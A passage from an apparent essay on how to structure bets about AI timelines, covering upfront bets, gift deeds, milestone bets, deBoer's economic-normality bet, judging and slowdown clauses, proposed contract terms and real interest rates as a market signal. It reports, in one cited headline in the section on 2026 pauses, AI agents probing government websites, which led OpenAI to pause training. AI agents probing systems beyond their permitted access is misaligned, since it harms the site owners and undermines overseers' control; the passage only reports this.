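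Better security is something the short side owns but can't easily spend, such as a house. Pledging it doesn't interfere with her plans for the next few years. One reader was ready to bet up to $10,000 on those terms. Colbourn was willing in principle, but he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. A court might also treat it as a mortgage with an illegally high interest rate and none of the required paperwork.

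That left Colbourn's reputation, which he said he valued more than the sums involved. The long side's greatest worry is that the short side will still expect the world to end within a year or two when the debt is due. She would then have little reason to protect her reputation, and she may believe that keeping the money could help save everyone. Grilo considered this and decided that the world would look much the same in 2028, so Colbourn would be no more alarmed than before. That assumption is less safe now than it was in 2024, because AI research at Anthropic appears to have sped up sharply over the past year.

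People also forget bets. A reader of Caplan's post thought Caplan was most likely to lose because one side would forget the bet or not bother to settle it 13 years later. Econlib's *I win a bet that I had forgotten* describes a ten-year bet on nuclear war in which the loser had to remind the winner. The winner thanked him and said that a surprising number of people had reneged on such bets. The winner noticed only when writing about the bet that a clause cancelled the debt if neither of them remembered it within two weeks of the due date.

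### Upfront bets on AI that nobody dies from

The comparison with a loan changes if the bet is about AI arriving rather than humanity ending. AI could do all remote work in 2030 while everyone stays alive and bank loans still have to be repaid. Reaching that milestone would cancel the debt from an upfront bet on it, but not the debt from a loan.

How much this is worth again depends on v. Suppose the short side gives the milestone a 50% chance within four years, and thinks that in a tenth of those cases she will be dead or the lender will be unable to collect. She can borrow at a real 8%, so for each $1 she borrows she would owe $1.36 after four years. The long side gives the milestone a 10% chance, could earn 5% elsewhere, and thinks there is a 90% chance she will pay if she owes him. He therefore needs a repayment of 1.05⁴/(0.9 × 0.9), or $1.50, for each dollar he gives her now.

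| Value of money to her if AI arrives and she is alive | Most she should agree to repay per $1 | Least he should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.58 | $1.50 |
| 0.5 | $1.97 | $1.50 |
| 0.2 | $1.61 | $1.50 |
| 0 | $1.36 | $1.50 |

Many terms would suit both sides if money stays useful after AI arrives. If she expects to be rich, she won't mind repaying an ordinary loan, so she gains little from having the debt cancelled. The bet in the bottom row is only an expensive loan. Paying in advance therefore helps most when v is moderately low, and it can't always make a bet worthwhile when v is close to zero.

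Somebody offered Grilo an upfront bet of this kind. Grilo would have paid $50,000 upfront and received $75,000 if AI couldn't automate the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031. The $75,000 was roughly what $50,000 would grow to at 4.5% annual interest over five and a half years, plus an extra fifth. At that interest rate, the other party would expect to break even if they gave the milestone a one-in-six chance.

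Grilo declined because the sum was a large part of his savings, and because he also thought AI would largely automate software engineering by 2031. He doubted only that this would make the economy grow explosively. He expected shares to return perhaps 10% a year, which would turn $50,000 into about $84,000, so he would have done worse with the bet than with shares even if he had been certain to win. Someone who is very sceptical about transformation may still expect an earlier milestone to be reached, and so be the wrong person to bet against it.

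### Shorter contracts and gift deeds

Two people who agree on a six-year upfront bet could instead make three two-year bets in a row. The forecaster from the opening section gives transformative AI a 10% chance by December 2028, 50% by December 2030 and 65% by December 2032. If she discounts future payments at 5% a year, these are the highest prices she should pay, ignoring the option of a loan.

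| Contract | Chance of arrival, if AI hasn't arrived already | Most she should repay per $1 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 to December 2028 | 10% | $1.23 |
| December 2028 to December 2030 | 44% | $1.98 |
| December 2030 to December 2032 | 30% | $1.58 |
| One contract for all six years | 65% | $3.83 |

Multiplying the prices of the three short contracts gives the price of the long one, so she loses nothing by splitting it up. The short contracts are much safer for him. If she renews at the end of 2028, she can keep the original dollar and pay him 23 cents. If she doesn't pay, he finds out after two years instead of six. They can also change the price as evidence comes in. But he may refuse to renew after a year of rapid progress, when she most wants the contract. They could fix the later prices at the start, but then he would be stuck with them.

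A deal between Colbourn and a donor called bruce comes close to this. As bruce (2025) explains in *Legal template for conditional gift deed*, he gave $5,000 to PauseAI US in March 2025. In return, Colbourn promised to pay him $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, provided that more than a billion biological humans are alive on each date. The total repayment is only 1.5 times the gift, compared with 2 times in Grilo's bet, but part of it is due much earlier, so the real return is about 21% a year in both.

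The billion-person threshold can cancel Colbourn's debt even if a catastrophe leaves survivors, whereas Caplan can claim his money if anyone is left. Writing the agreement as a pair of gifts is also meant to make it easier to enforce than a wager, though bruce doesn't promise it would hold up in court. He suggests the parties could set the repayment in units of a share index instead of dollars. The long side would then recover the market return he gave up, and they would only have to agree on a premium for the risk.

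### Payment in something other than dollars

If v is low because everyone will be richer, the parties can bet shares of their wealth. For example, the long side could promise 1% of his net worth if AI arrives, and the short side could promise 2% of hers if it doesn't. Suppose AI makes both of them five times richer. A dollar is then worth perhaps a fifth as much to her, but his 1% is five times as many dollars, so the payment matters to her about as much as it would today. The method fails if she expects to be dead, or if he has lost his job to AI and owns nothing. It also gives each side a reason to hide assets.

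Kokotajlo considered these problems long before his debate with Cotra and Erdil. In 2020 he thought there was about an even chance that by 2030 the world would pass a point after which he could no longer influence how AI turned out. He expected to have no use for money after that point, and he thought a cheap loan was a better way to get money before it than any bet. But he lacked other people's help, so in *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (Kokotajlo, 2020) he proposed other trades.

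- He would pay someone now, and if that person later came round to his view, they would admit publicly that he had been right and give him a platform.
- He would pay someone to discuss timelines with him for two hours on the record, with the right to a second conversation later.
- Someone would spend a share of their working hours on his projects for five years, and he would spend the same share on theirs for the rest of his life.

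The exchange of working hours is an upfront bet with labour as the stake. Kokotajlo receives the help while it can still make a difference, and if he is right about AI, he may never have to return it. The objection about loans doesn't apply, because he can't borrow a good researcher's time from a bank. But he thought five years was probably too much to ask, and nobody could force him to keep his side of the bet in 2026 or later.

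Public credit is easier to promise but hard to collect, because the person who owes it decides whether it is due. Anyone honest enough to admit a mistake under such an agreement would probably admit it without one. The conversations were the most practical idea. One researcher with longer timelines put the price of four hours of conversation at no more than $4,000, though he doubted that talking would change what either of them did.

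*Betting on AI risk*, an essay on the blog Strange Loop Canon, also recommends staking time and reputation. It argues that someone who expects a sudden catastrophe, with no visible warning even an hour before, has no useful financial bet to make. She can still make specific public predictions and gain influence if they come true. This only works if the predicted events happen before the catastrophe. Indicator bets, which are made on measurable events expected before or with transformative AI, rely on the same idea.

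### Moving the deadline

Grilo also offered an ordinary bet in January 2025. He would pay $10,000 if a Metaculus question on superintelligent AI resolved by the end of 2028, and receive $10,000 if it didn't, both adjusted for inflation. No money would change hands if the question resolved ambiguously. He was willing to set a later deadline for anyone who thought 2028 too early or doubted that he would pay.

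In his example, the short side gives superintelligence a 60% chance of arriving by the deadline and thinks she has an 80% chance of being paid if she wins. Her expected profit is 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4, or 8% of the stake. This is the break-even rule with v at 0.8, which makes an even-money bet acceptable once her probability of superintelligence reaches 56%.

The deadline has to move a lot when v is low. The next table is for a forecaster whose median arrival date is four years after December 2026 and who gives arrival the same chance each year.

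| Value of a won dollar (v) | Probability she needs | Deadline that gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | December 2030 |
| 0.8 | 56% | August 2031 |
| 0.5 | 67% | Spring 2033 |
| 0.2 | 83% | Spring 2037 |

If the yearly chance falls after 2030, as it would if computing power grew more slowly, the later dates move back even further. For someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI never arrives, no deadline can give an 83% chance that it arrives in time. Grilo accepts that no date would suit someone pessimistic enough about being paid.

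People could believe in short timelines and still refuse Grilo's bet, though he wrote, when nobody had taken it, that they probably didn't believe in them. Vojta, a reader who thought superintelligence would probably be bad news, described the bet as a choice between being dead with an extra $10,000 and paying $10,000. He suggested that Grilo pay him $10,000 at once and get back more if the world was still going in January 2029. He would have refused to repay $20,000 but might have considered $15,000. On the figures Grilo used for Colbourn, a 5% return and a 90% chance of repayment, Grilo would have needed only about $13,500 back, so a deal was possible.

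The Metaculus question is also very hard to satisfy, because it requires AI that can match the best humans at every task people could do in 2021, including professional sport, if necessary by designing robots for the task. Someone could be confident that AI will do nearly all remote work by 2028 and still expect to lose the bet.

Raising the odds is usually better than moving the deadline. For a short side with a four-year median and a v of 0.2, odds of 5:1 with a December 2030 deadline are as good as even money with a 2037 deadline, and both sides learn the result six years sooner. A long side who gives the event less than a one-in-six chance can accept those odds, but he also has to show that he could pay $50,000 against her $10,000 stake just after AI has transformed the world. If she doesn't believe he could, only a bet that pays her first is worth taking.

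## Writing terms that test the claim and can be settled

A bet on a badly chosen indicator can make the wrong person pay. If AI reaches the indicator's threshold years before it changes the economy, someone who correctly expected a slow transformation loses. Someone who correctly expected a fast one loses if the indicator responds too slowly to show the change by the deadline.

### Milestones that AI reached too soon

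In April 2022 a forum post gave a chance of more than 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu replied in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offering to bet up to $1,000 that at most one of seven milestones would be reached by the deadline. They offered even odds for a deadline of 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, the other side had to risk $3 for every $1 it could win.

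Barnett later went through the list and explained what he had got wrong.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge | Guessing scores 25%, and the trend pointed to 90% within a few years |
| A training run of over 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | Compute was doubling every six months, fast enough to lose them this one easily |
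| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest coding problems in APPS, at the first attempt | Incorrect programs could pass the tests |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold was probably easier to win than he had heard |
| A robot that reliably does the dishes at close to human speed | He still thought they were right about this |
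| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Most drivers cover much more than that in a lifetime |

Two people accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 against $500 on 2026, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on 2030. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even.

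Within months, a new model did far better on MATH. Barnett then downloaded the problems for the first time and found that many were simple. He also learned that the previous best score, 6.9%, had come from a version of GPT-2, an already old and small model. He now gave himself a 50% chance of winning the 2026 bet and a 25% chance of winning the 2030 one, exactly break-even in both cases. He conceded on 16 March 2023, almost three years before the first deadline, and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December 2023.

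One reader thought Barnett should now accept the forecast he had bet against. Barnett disagreed, because he saw a huge gap between doing well on benchmarks and reshaping the economy. Over two years, his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, and his median date for AI that radically changes human life from about 2070 to 2047. He had been badly wrong about the milestones, but losing the bet did not settle whether he was wrong about transformation.

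The robot and car milestones had the opposite problem, because, as several readers argued, an AI could become extremely dangerous through software alone, without being able to wash dishes. The person who wrote the original post expected only the MMLU and APPS milestones to be met in his scenario. He had also claimed a chance of just over 30%, while the bets made sense only for someone who gave the milestones at least a 50% or 75% chance. Barnett correctly answered that the milestones were much easier than AGI, but refusing the bet was still weak evidence about anyone's timeline.

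Before choosing an indicator, each side can estimate how likely it is to be reached if the main claim is true and if it is false. Suppose they start with a 45% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all remote work by December 2032. If an indicator has a 90% chance of being reached if that claim is true and a 70% chance if it is false, reaching it raises their estimate only to 51%. If the chance when the claim is false is 30% instead, reaching the indicator raises their estimate to 71%. Barnett and Besiroglu's list was closer to the first example.

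### An economy that stays normal until 2029

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who is sceptical about AI, offered to bet the blogger Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would remain "normal" for three years. Alexander had rewritten the scenario *AI 2027* in a livelier style, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us*. The economist Arnold Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic statistics because people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

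deBoer would win only if all 17 of his conditions held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them in full, and Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* lets people trade on each one with play money. The last column gives the prices in April 2026, in the order of the conditions.

| Area | Conditions | Chance of holding |
|---|---|---|
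| Labour market | Unemployment at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 in the labour force; no occupational category loses half its jobs | 89%, 87%, 71% |
| Growth | Real GDP between 30% lower and 35% higher; productivity growth at most 8% in any year and 20% over three | 86%, 78% |
| Prices and shares | S&P 500 between 60% lower and 225% higher; inflation averages −2% to 18% a year | 87%, 89% |
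| Companies | Median Fortune 500 profit margin between 2% and 35%; five largest firms at most 65% of the S&P 500 | 88%, 91% |
| White-collar work | Professional and business jobs fall at most 35%; jobs in five named occupations fall at most 45%; real pay in computing and mathematics falls at most 60%; graduates earn at least 30% more than people who finished only high school | 87%, 85%, 92%, 87% |
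| Inequality | Gini coefficient below 0.60; top 1% get under 35% of income; top 0.1% own under 30% of wealth; median household income falls at most 40% relative to the mean | 92%, 85%, 87%, 89% |

Alexander replied that his median for AGI was the early 2030s and that effects this large might take a few more years. He offered the same bet for 2036, according to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, a blog post from the time. TBPN Digest's summary of an interview with deBoer, *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), reports that deBoer saw this as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. The two had not agreed on a date.

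His complaint is fair for some forecasts. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said that month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who believed that and expected employers to act on it quickly should have welcomed deBoer's terms. But Alexander's answer followed from his forecast.

Even someone who expects AI to transform the economy by the end of 2032 should expect deBoer to win. On the year-by-year path set out earlier for such a transformation, AI has displaced only 3% of workers by the end of 2028, and output is still growing 3% a year. If another 4% of workers are unemployed for ordinary reasons, unemployment passes 18% early in 2031. Three-year output growth first exceeds 35% at the end of 2031. A February 2033 deadline would have separated the two views much better than either 2029 or 2036.

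Averages over long periods can hide even more. A reader of deBoer's offer described a bet with the AI Futures team that US growth would not average more than 20% a year over any five-year period up to 2030. On the same path, growth reaches 48% in 2032 but averages only 17.6% a year from 2028 to 2032.

deBoer also had to choose thresholds that an ordinary disaster wouldn't cross. He wrote under Kling's post that readers found his 18% limit on unemployment absurdly high, but that unemployment had reached 15% only about five years earlier, for reasons unrelated to AI. Thresholds this wide have a cost too. As one Manifold trader pointed out, output could grow by nearly 35% in three years, which would be extraordinary, and deBoer would still win.

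### Seventeen conditions at once

If each of 17 independent conditions has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9¹⁷, or 17%. Multiplying the April prices for the individual conditions gives 8%. Yet in late February the traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning on all 17. The two months between the two sets of prices can't explain most of the difference.

The traders must therefore expect the conditions to hold or fail together, which makes sense. A depression would raise unemployment, cut output and lower stock prices at the same time, and so might AI that replaced office workers quickly. The 61% chance that all 17 hold is not far below the highest it could be, which is 71%, the chance of the least likely condition.

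We can also use the prices to estimate roughly how many conditions would fail together. The 17 chances of failure add up to an average of 2.3 failures. If the chance of at least one failure is 39%, then an average of about six conditions fail in the cases where deBoer loses (2.3/0.39).

Some of the individual prices are probably too low, because a trader gains little by correcting a price from 90% to 99% if the market won't settle for three years. One trader thought every condition except the occupational one had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, which would make the bet almost entirely about that condition.

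Kling gave deBoer about a 60% chance over three years, close to the market's estimate, but thought many or all of the benchmarks would be breached over six to eight years. He also thought the occupational condition was rash, because a tiny category might shrink from 200,000 to 100,000 jobs and decide the whole bet. *zeshen's shortform* took deBoer's side on every condition except this one.

DeBoer didn't define "occupational category". The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes figures for broad groups, such as healthcare support, and for narrow occupations, such as interpreters and translators. Suppose there are 500 narrow occupations, and each independently has a 1-in-2,000 chance of losing half its jobs within three years. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9995⁵⁰⁰, or 22%. With 25 broad groups and the same chance for each, it is just over 1%. Manifold traders disagreed about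 which reading was right, and one thought interpreters and translators were already very vulnerable to AI.

A minimum category size would have fixed most of this. One reader suggested counting only categories with at least a million jobs. The terms should also name the version of the classification, so that nobody wins because statisticians moved jobs from one category to another.

Barnett and Besiroglu had made a similar mistake by agreeing to lose if any two of seven milestones were reached. If the milestones had been independent, a 23% chance for each would have been enough to give them an even chance of losing, so a person can think every milestone unlikely and still be wrong to bet against the list.

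### Bets that are still open

*I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025) describes a much simpler economic bet. If US unemployment averages more than 8% over 2027, Grilo will donate $2,000 to a cause that Manheim chooses. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to a cause that Grilo chooses. Manheim should expect to gain if he thinks the chance of unemployment that high is more than one in three, and Grilo should expect to gain if he thinks it is less.

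This bet has one condition and a public source, but it isn't a clean test of AI timelines. Manheim took it partly because he expected short timelines and partly because he was pessimistic about US economic policy and the risk of a recession. If unemployment exceeds 8%, people could argue for years about the cause. On the path to transformation by 2032, AI displaces only 1.6% of workers by the end of 2027, so a win for Grilo would be almost no evidence about the two-to-six-year window.

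Manheim said the odds were close to fair on his own view and that he was betting mainly to put that view on record. Another reader, Dan Keys, objected that people should bet only when they expect a substantial profit, because onlookers learn less from a bet at roughly fair odds. Grilo had also offered Thomas Kwa, who works on AI timelines, the same bet for 2029 at $10,000 against $5,000. Kwa declined because he had no strong view on unemployment.

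Energy use might divide the two sides more sharply. Kwa said that the median AI expert gave a 30% chance that world energy use would grow by at least 25% in a single year before 2035, while the median superforecaster gave less than 1%. Those two could agree on any odds between about 2.3:1 and 99:1. Grilo offered $12,000 against $4,000, which is break-even for someone who thinks the chance is 25%. Kwa had said "more than 25%, maybe", but he didn't accept.

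Caplan and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, chose a much later date. Under the terms Caplan gives in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, inflation-adjusted world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even on average if his chance of winning is one in six.

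Counting both booms and collapses suits Karnofsky, who expects AI to change the economy dramatically but isn't sure in which direction. Output that grows 3% a year reaches only 1.8 times its starting level in 20 years, so ordinary growth won't decide the bet, though a nuclear war could. But the bet is slow to settle even when growth is very fast. On the path to transformation by 2032, output is about 2.5 times its 2024 level at the end of 2032 and doesn't pass four times that level until 2033 or 2034, so someone who was right about the window could still be waiting for Caplan to pay when it closes.

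The AI Futures Project invited sceptics of *AI 2027* to bet against it, and its *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* announced two bets in 2025. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the group's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, bet that by April 2028 the scenario would look less accurate than Kokotajlo's older forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kulveit pays $800 if he is wrong and gets $100 if he is right.

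The group found that most other offers depended on whether there would be an intelligence explosion in 2027 or 2028. Ten $100 bets on that question are effectively one $1,000 bet. The group asked instead for conditional bets, such as bets on what would happen if there were an explosion, which are cancelled if there isn't one. People can learn something from these bets even when they already agree about the date.

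Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a bet over dinner after their 2023 debate. Kokotajlo isn't a programmer, but he had many ideas for machine-learning experiments. He expected that within four years, by late 2027, AI assistants would basically replace the engineers he needed to run most of these experiments. He would still design them and interpret the results. By Kokotajlo's account, Erdil thought this probably wouldn't happen within 15 years. They staked no money, but agreed that whoever was wrong in late 2027 would move towards the other's view.

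That is a good indicator because they disagreed strongly about it and because it comes well before AI can do all remote work. Kokotajlo now looks likely to win, since AI agents did all the engineering in the test by Kirgis and colleagues. The terms are weak in that they rely on the words "most" and "basically", and the best witness is Kokotajlo himself.

| Short side v long side | Short side risks, to win | Short side breaks even at | Deadline | Standing in December 2026 |
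|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomás B. v Barnett and Besiroglu | $500, $500 | 50% | January 2026 | Long side conceded in 2023 |
| Helm-Burger v Barnett and Besiroglu | $1,500, $500 | 75% | January 2030 | Long side conceded in 2023 |
| Alexander v deBoer | $5,000, $5,000 | 50% | February 2029 | Offered, but no agreed date |
| Manheim v Grilo | $1,000, $2,000 | 33% | End of 2027 | Open; the year it covers is about to start |
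| Kokotajlo v Erdil | No money | | Late 2027 | Open, and leaning towards Kokotajlo |
| AI Futures Project v Kulveit | $100, $800 | 11% | April 2028 | Open |
| AI Futures Project v Basch | $100, $100 | 50% | End of 2028 | Open |
| Karnofsky v Caplan | $1,000, $5,000 | 17% | End of 2044 | Open |

### Who decides

Official statistics need the least judgement, but agencies can stop publishing them or change what they measure. When a reader asked Grilo what would happen without reliable unemployment data, he answered that the bet would follow the rate reported by FRED, the US Federal Reserve's database, even if that rate had become unreliable. If FRED stopped reporting it, the two sides could agree on a similar source. Manheim later suggested appointing an arbiter or calling the bet off if political pressure halted the data, and Grilo was happy to do that if both agreed that the figures had changed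 significantly. Settling this before signing would have been safer, because one side may already be losing when the problem arises.

Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, but the terms offset some of that advantage because Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it merely plausible that output crossed a threshold. Caplan must also count production that official figures miss, such as autonomous AIs building things in space for their own purposes. He named three backup judges in case he dies or becomes incapacitated.

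But another clause cancels the payment if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the bet is settled, though a backup judge still declares a winner. A catastrophe that halved world output might well kill one of them, so Karnofsky could be right about the disaster and receive nothing. Trusting an opponent to pay can work for $5,000 between people with reputations to protect, but it would be a poor model for strangers or larger sums.

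A named third person is a better judge if they can see the evidence. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web company Vercel, will decide whether AI has reached the superhuman coder milestone. If an AI company reaches it internally and keeps the model secret, Rauch may not know until after the deadline. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, had to leave much of its best evidence out of its report. The terms should specify whether unreleased models count and whose confirmation is enough.

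Kulveit's bet needs more judgement, because somebody has to compare the accuracy of two long scenarios. The two sides agreed that "some subset" of a pool will decide, made up of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, Daniel Eth, and the top three AIs at the time. A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but it needs a rule for choosing its members. Without one, each side can argue for the members it prefers.

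Barnett and Besiroglu wrote the most detailed procedures. Their terms required the robot to have an error rate below 1%, and in a dispute they would email the first author of the relevant paper to ask whether the robot qualified. For the $1 billion training run, they would take the lowest price from three named cloud companies and adjust it for falling costs. They also excluded results from models trained on the test questions. These terms would have made the bet easy to settle, but the milestones were still easier than they looked.

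### When developers or governments hold AI back

Another reader was willing to take Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet, but wanted it cancelled if the major labs deliberately slowed down. Someone pointed out that OpenAI had finished GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent months evaluating it before releasing it in March 2023. That left unclear whether such a delay counted as slowing down, and whether one lab was enough or it would take several. The reader couldn't decide, because OpenAI had built the model very fast and then taken its time releasing it.

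In 2026 there were several pauses of this kind.

- OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026).
- Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).
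- In September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026) reported that it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.
- OpenAI also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

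A clause that cancelled a bet after any deliberate pause would have cancelled every open bet by the end of August. That would have been absurd, because if time horizons double every four months, stopping all progress for two weeks leaves them only about 8% shorter than they would have been. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved nearly twice as fast over the year to October, despite the company's pause.

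There is still a good case for a narrower clause covering government-imposed slowdowns. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so someone relying on them has made no claim about what happens if governments impose one. If a treaty stops AI development in 2029, the long side shouldn't win money as if it had been right about the technology.

Sceptics can reply that a forecast of what will happen should include politics. Someone deciding whether to save for retirement needs to know when AI will arrive, not when it would have arrived if nobody had interfered. A cancellation clause also gives someone betting on short timelines an excuse to get out of a bet she is about to lose. Bets with and without the clause are both reasonable, but they need different odds.

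Suppose there is a 20% chance of a serious slowdown before December 2032, and that if one happens, AI has a 15% chance of being able to do nearly all remote work by that date. If the overall chance is 45%, the chance without a slowdown is (0.45 − 0.2 × 0.15)/0.8, or about 53%. Cancelling the bet after a slowdown therefore moves the break-even odds from 1.2:1 against to slightly better than even. Someone betting on a longer timeline who accepts this clause without getting better odds in return gives up about eight percentage points.

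It is harder to decide whether a slowdown was deliberate. In 2023, Kokotajlo suggested judging this by the largest training run of 2030. If it used about as much compute as the largest runs of 2023, he said, governments must have cracked down. If it used orders of magnitude more on the same sort of AI and AGI still hadn't arrived, he would happily say he was wrong. Grok 4 had already used about 25 times as much compute as GPT-4 by July 2025, so it is becoming harder to attribute a delay in AGI to a government crackdown.

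Compute is a useful check because outsiders can estimate it, but it can't show whether a halt in its growth was deliberate, since cautious lenders or a war over Taiwan could also cause one. A workable clause should require a public act, such as a law or an announced halt, that lasts long enough to matter. It should exclude ordinary safety testing, delayed releases, and shortages of money, chips or electricity.

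If AI development stops for six months, extending the deadline by six months is usually fairer than cancelling the bet, which would let the losing side escape. The bettor who predicted the shorter timeline should have to claim the extension soon after the halt begins, so that she can't search through old announcements for an excuse just before the deadline.

### Terms for December 2028 to December 2032

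A single event can't test speed, ability and economic effect at the same time, so the following terms split the short side's $1,000 stake into three bets.

| Event | Deadline | Short side risks, to win |
|---|---|---|
| METR publishes an 80% time horizon of at least 167 hours (a work-month) for any AI | 31 December 2028 | $200, $200 |
| AI can do the work of a competent remote employee in at least nine of ten named occupations | 31 December 2032 | $600, $600 |
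| US real GDP in 2032 is at least 20% higher than in 2030 | 31 December 2032 | $200, $800 |

An event counts if it happens before December 2028. The odds are rough starting points, and they assume that money is worth the same to both sides whoever wins.

Even odds suit the first bet because horizons would reach the threshold in February 2028 if they doubled every four months, and in July 2029 if they doubled every seven. The odds for the second bet start from the 45% estimate for remote work and allow for a deadline extension after a slowdown. The odds for the third start from the 17% estimate for economic transformation. They also allow for the extension, and for 20% growth in two years being an easier test than full transformation. A recovery from a recession is very unlikely to produce that much growth, but a war economy could, since US output grew 18.9% in 1942 alone.

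These clauses deal with the details:

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Occupations | Software developer, accountant, paralegal, customer-support agent, technical writer, graphic designer, insurance underwriter, financial analyst, market researcher, executive assistant |
| Standard of work | In published trials, AI does the job for a real employer for at least three months. Its work is at least as good as the median employee's, with no more supervision and at no greater cost. |
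| Unreleased models | They count if an independent tester named in the terms has tested them and publishes the result by the deadline. |
| Cheating | Results don't count if the developer trained on the test's questions or the AI exploited a flaw in the scoring. |
| Statistics | The GDP bet uses the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's figures as they stand on 30 June 2033, or the official successor series. |
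| Missing measurements | If METR stops measuring horizons this long, both sides accept another tester. If they can't agree on one by the deadline, that bet alone is cancelled. |
| Judges | Each side picks one judge from a list of five that the other has written, and those two pick a third. All three name replacements. A majority decides within 60 days and gives written reasons. |
| Slowdown | The clock stops if a US law or order halts the training of the most capable models, or if two of the three leading developers publicly halt it, for at least 90 days. Remaining deadlines, and the years used for GDP, then move back by the length of the halt, with GDP measured to the nearest whole year. |
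| Claiming a slowdown | The short side must notify the judges within 30 days of the halt reaching 90 days. If halts add up to more than two years, the unsettled bets are cancelled. |
| Death | A party's estate takes over that party's side. |
| Payment | The loser pays within three months of each decision, adjusted for US inflation. |

The terms require a three-month trial because an AI could do well on short tests and still fail to learn a job. This requirement favours the side betting on longer timelines, since AI might be good enough before anybody has published a trial in nine occupations. Either side should therefore be free to pay for such a trial.

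OpenAI's and Anthropic's August pauses were too short and too limited to stop the clock. OpenAI's broader pause in September could stop it only if it lasted 90 days and a second leading developer also stopped training.

The combined result shows which part of the forecast was wrong.

| What happens | Short side's result |
|---|---|
| All three events | Wins $1,600 |
| Long software tasks and remote work, but no economic boom | Wins $600 |
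| Long software tasks only | Loses $600 |
| None of them | Loses $1,000 |

Someone with Barnett's 2022 views, who underestimated how well AI would do on tests but was right that it would change the world slowly, would have lost his whole stake on the old list of milestones. On these terms, he would pay $200 when the software milestone was reached. He would still finish $600 ahead if, by the end of 2032, AI couldn't do most remote jobs and economic growth hadn't sharply accelerated.

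## Betting through financial markets

Someone who can't find an opponent for a private bet can trade in financial markets, where there is nearly always a buyer or a seller. Market prices also give some idea of what investors expect. The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in early 2023 that the long-term real (after-inflation) interest rate is the best price to watch.

### Why a short timeline should raise interest rates

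People save to spend more later. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, an extra dollar will matter less to them then, so they have less reason to save, and if they expect to be dead by then, they have no reason to. In both cases people save less and try to borrow more, and interest rates rise until enough of them are willing to lend.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, give the standard formula. With extinction risk written separately, it is

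r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²V

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience to spend, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, and g is the expected yearly growth in consumption. γ measures how much people dislike consuming far more in some years than in others, and V is the variance of growth. The last term lowers the rate because people save more when the future is uncertain.

The next table sets ρ at 1% and ignores uncertainty.

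| What people expect every year | Real rate if γ is 1 | Real rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth | 3% | 5% |
| 10% growth | 11% | 21% |
| 2% growth and a 5% risk of extinction | 8% | 10% |

Uncertainty about growth lowers these figures somewhat. If growth had a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate would be half a point lower for γ = 1 and two points lower for γ = 2.

Actual rates are much lower than those in the second and third rows. On 23 November 2026, US inflation-linked government bonds yielded 2.58% for five years, 2.78% for ten and 3.19% for 30, according to the German site aktiencheck's *US-Anleihen* (2026). The record for the ten-year yield is 4.41%, from January 2000.

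When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, the 30-year real yield was 1.6%, and they concluded that markets were decisively rejecting timelines of under ten years. They also found that in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, higher real rates had usually come before faster growth. The evidence on extinction is less direct. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people there saved more, which suggests that people save less when they expect to die sooner.

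The link to growth can fail if AI brings new goods that people badly want, or if people care mostly about keeping up with their neighbours. In either case, an extra dollar could stay valuable even to someone much richer. These exceptions don't weaken the link to extinction.

### How far the window should move yields

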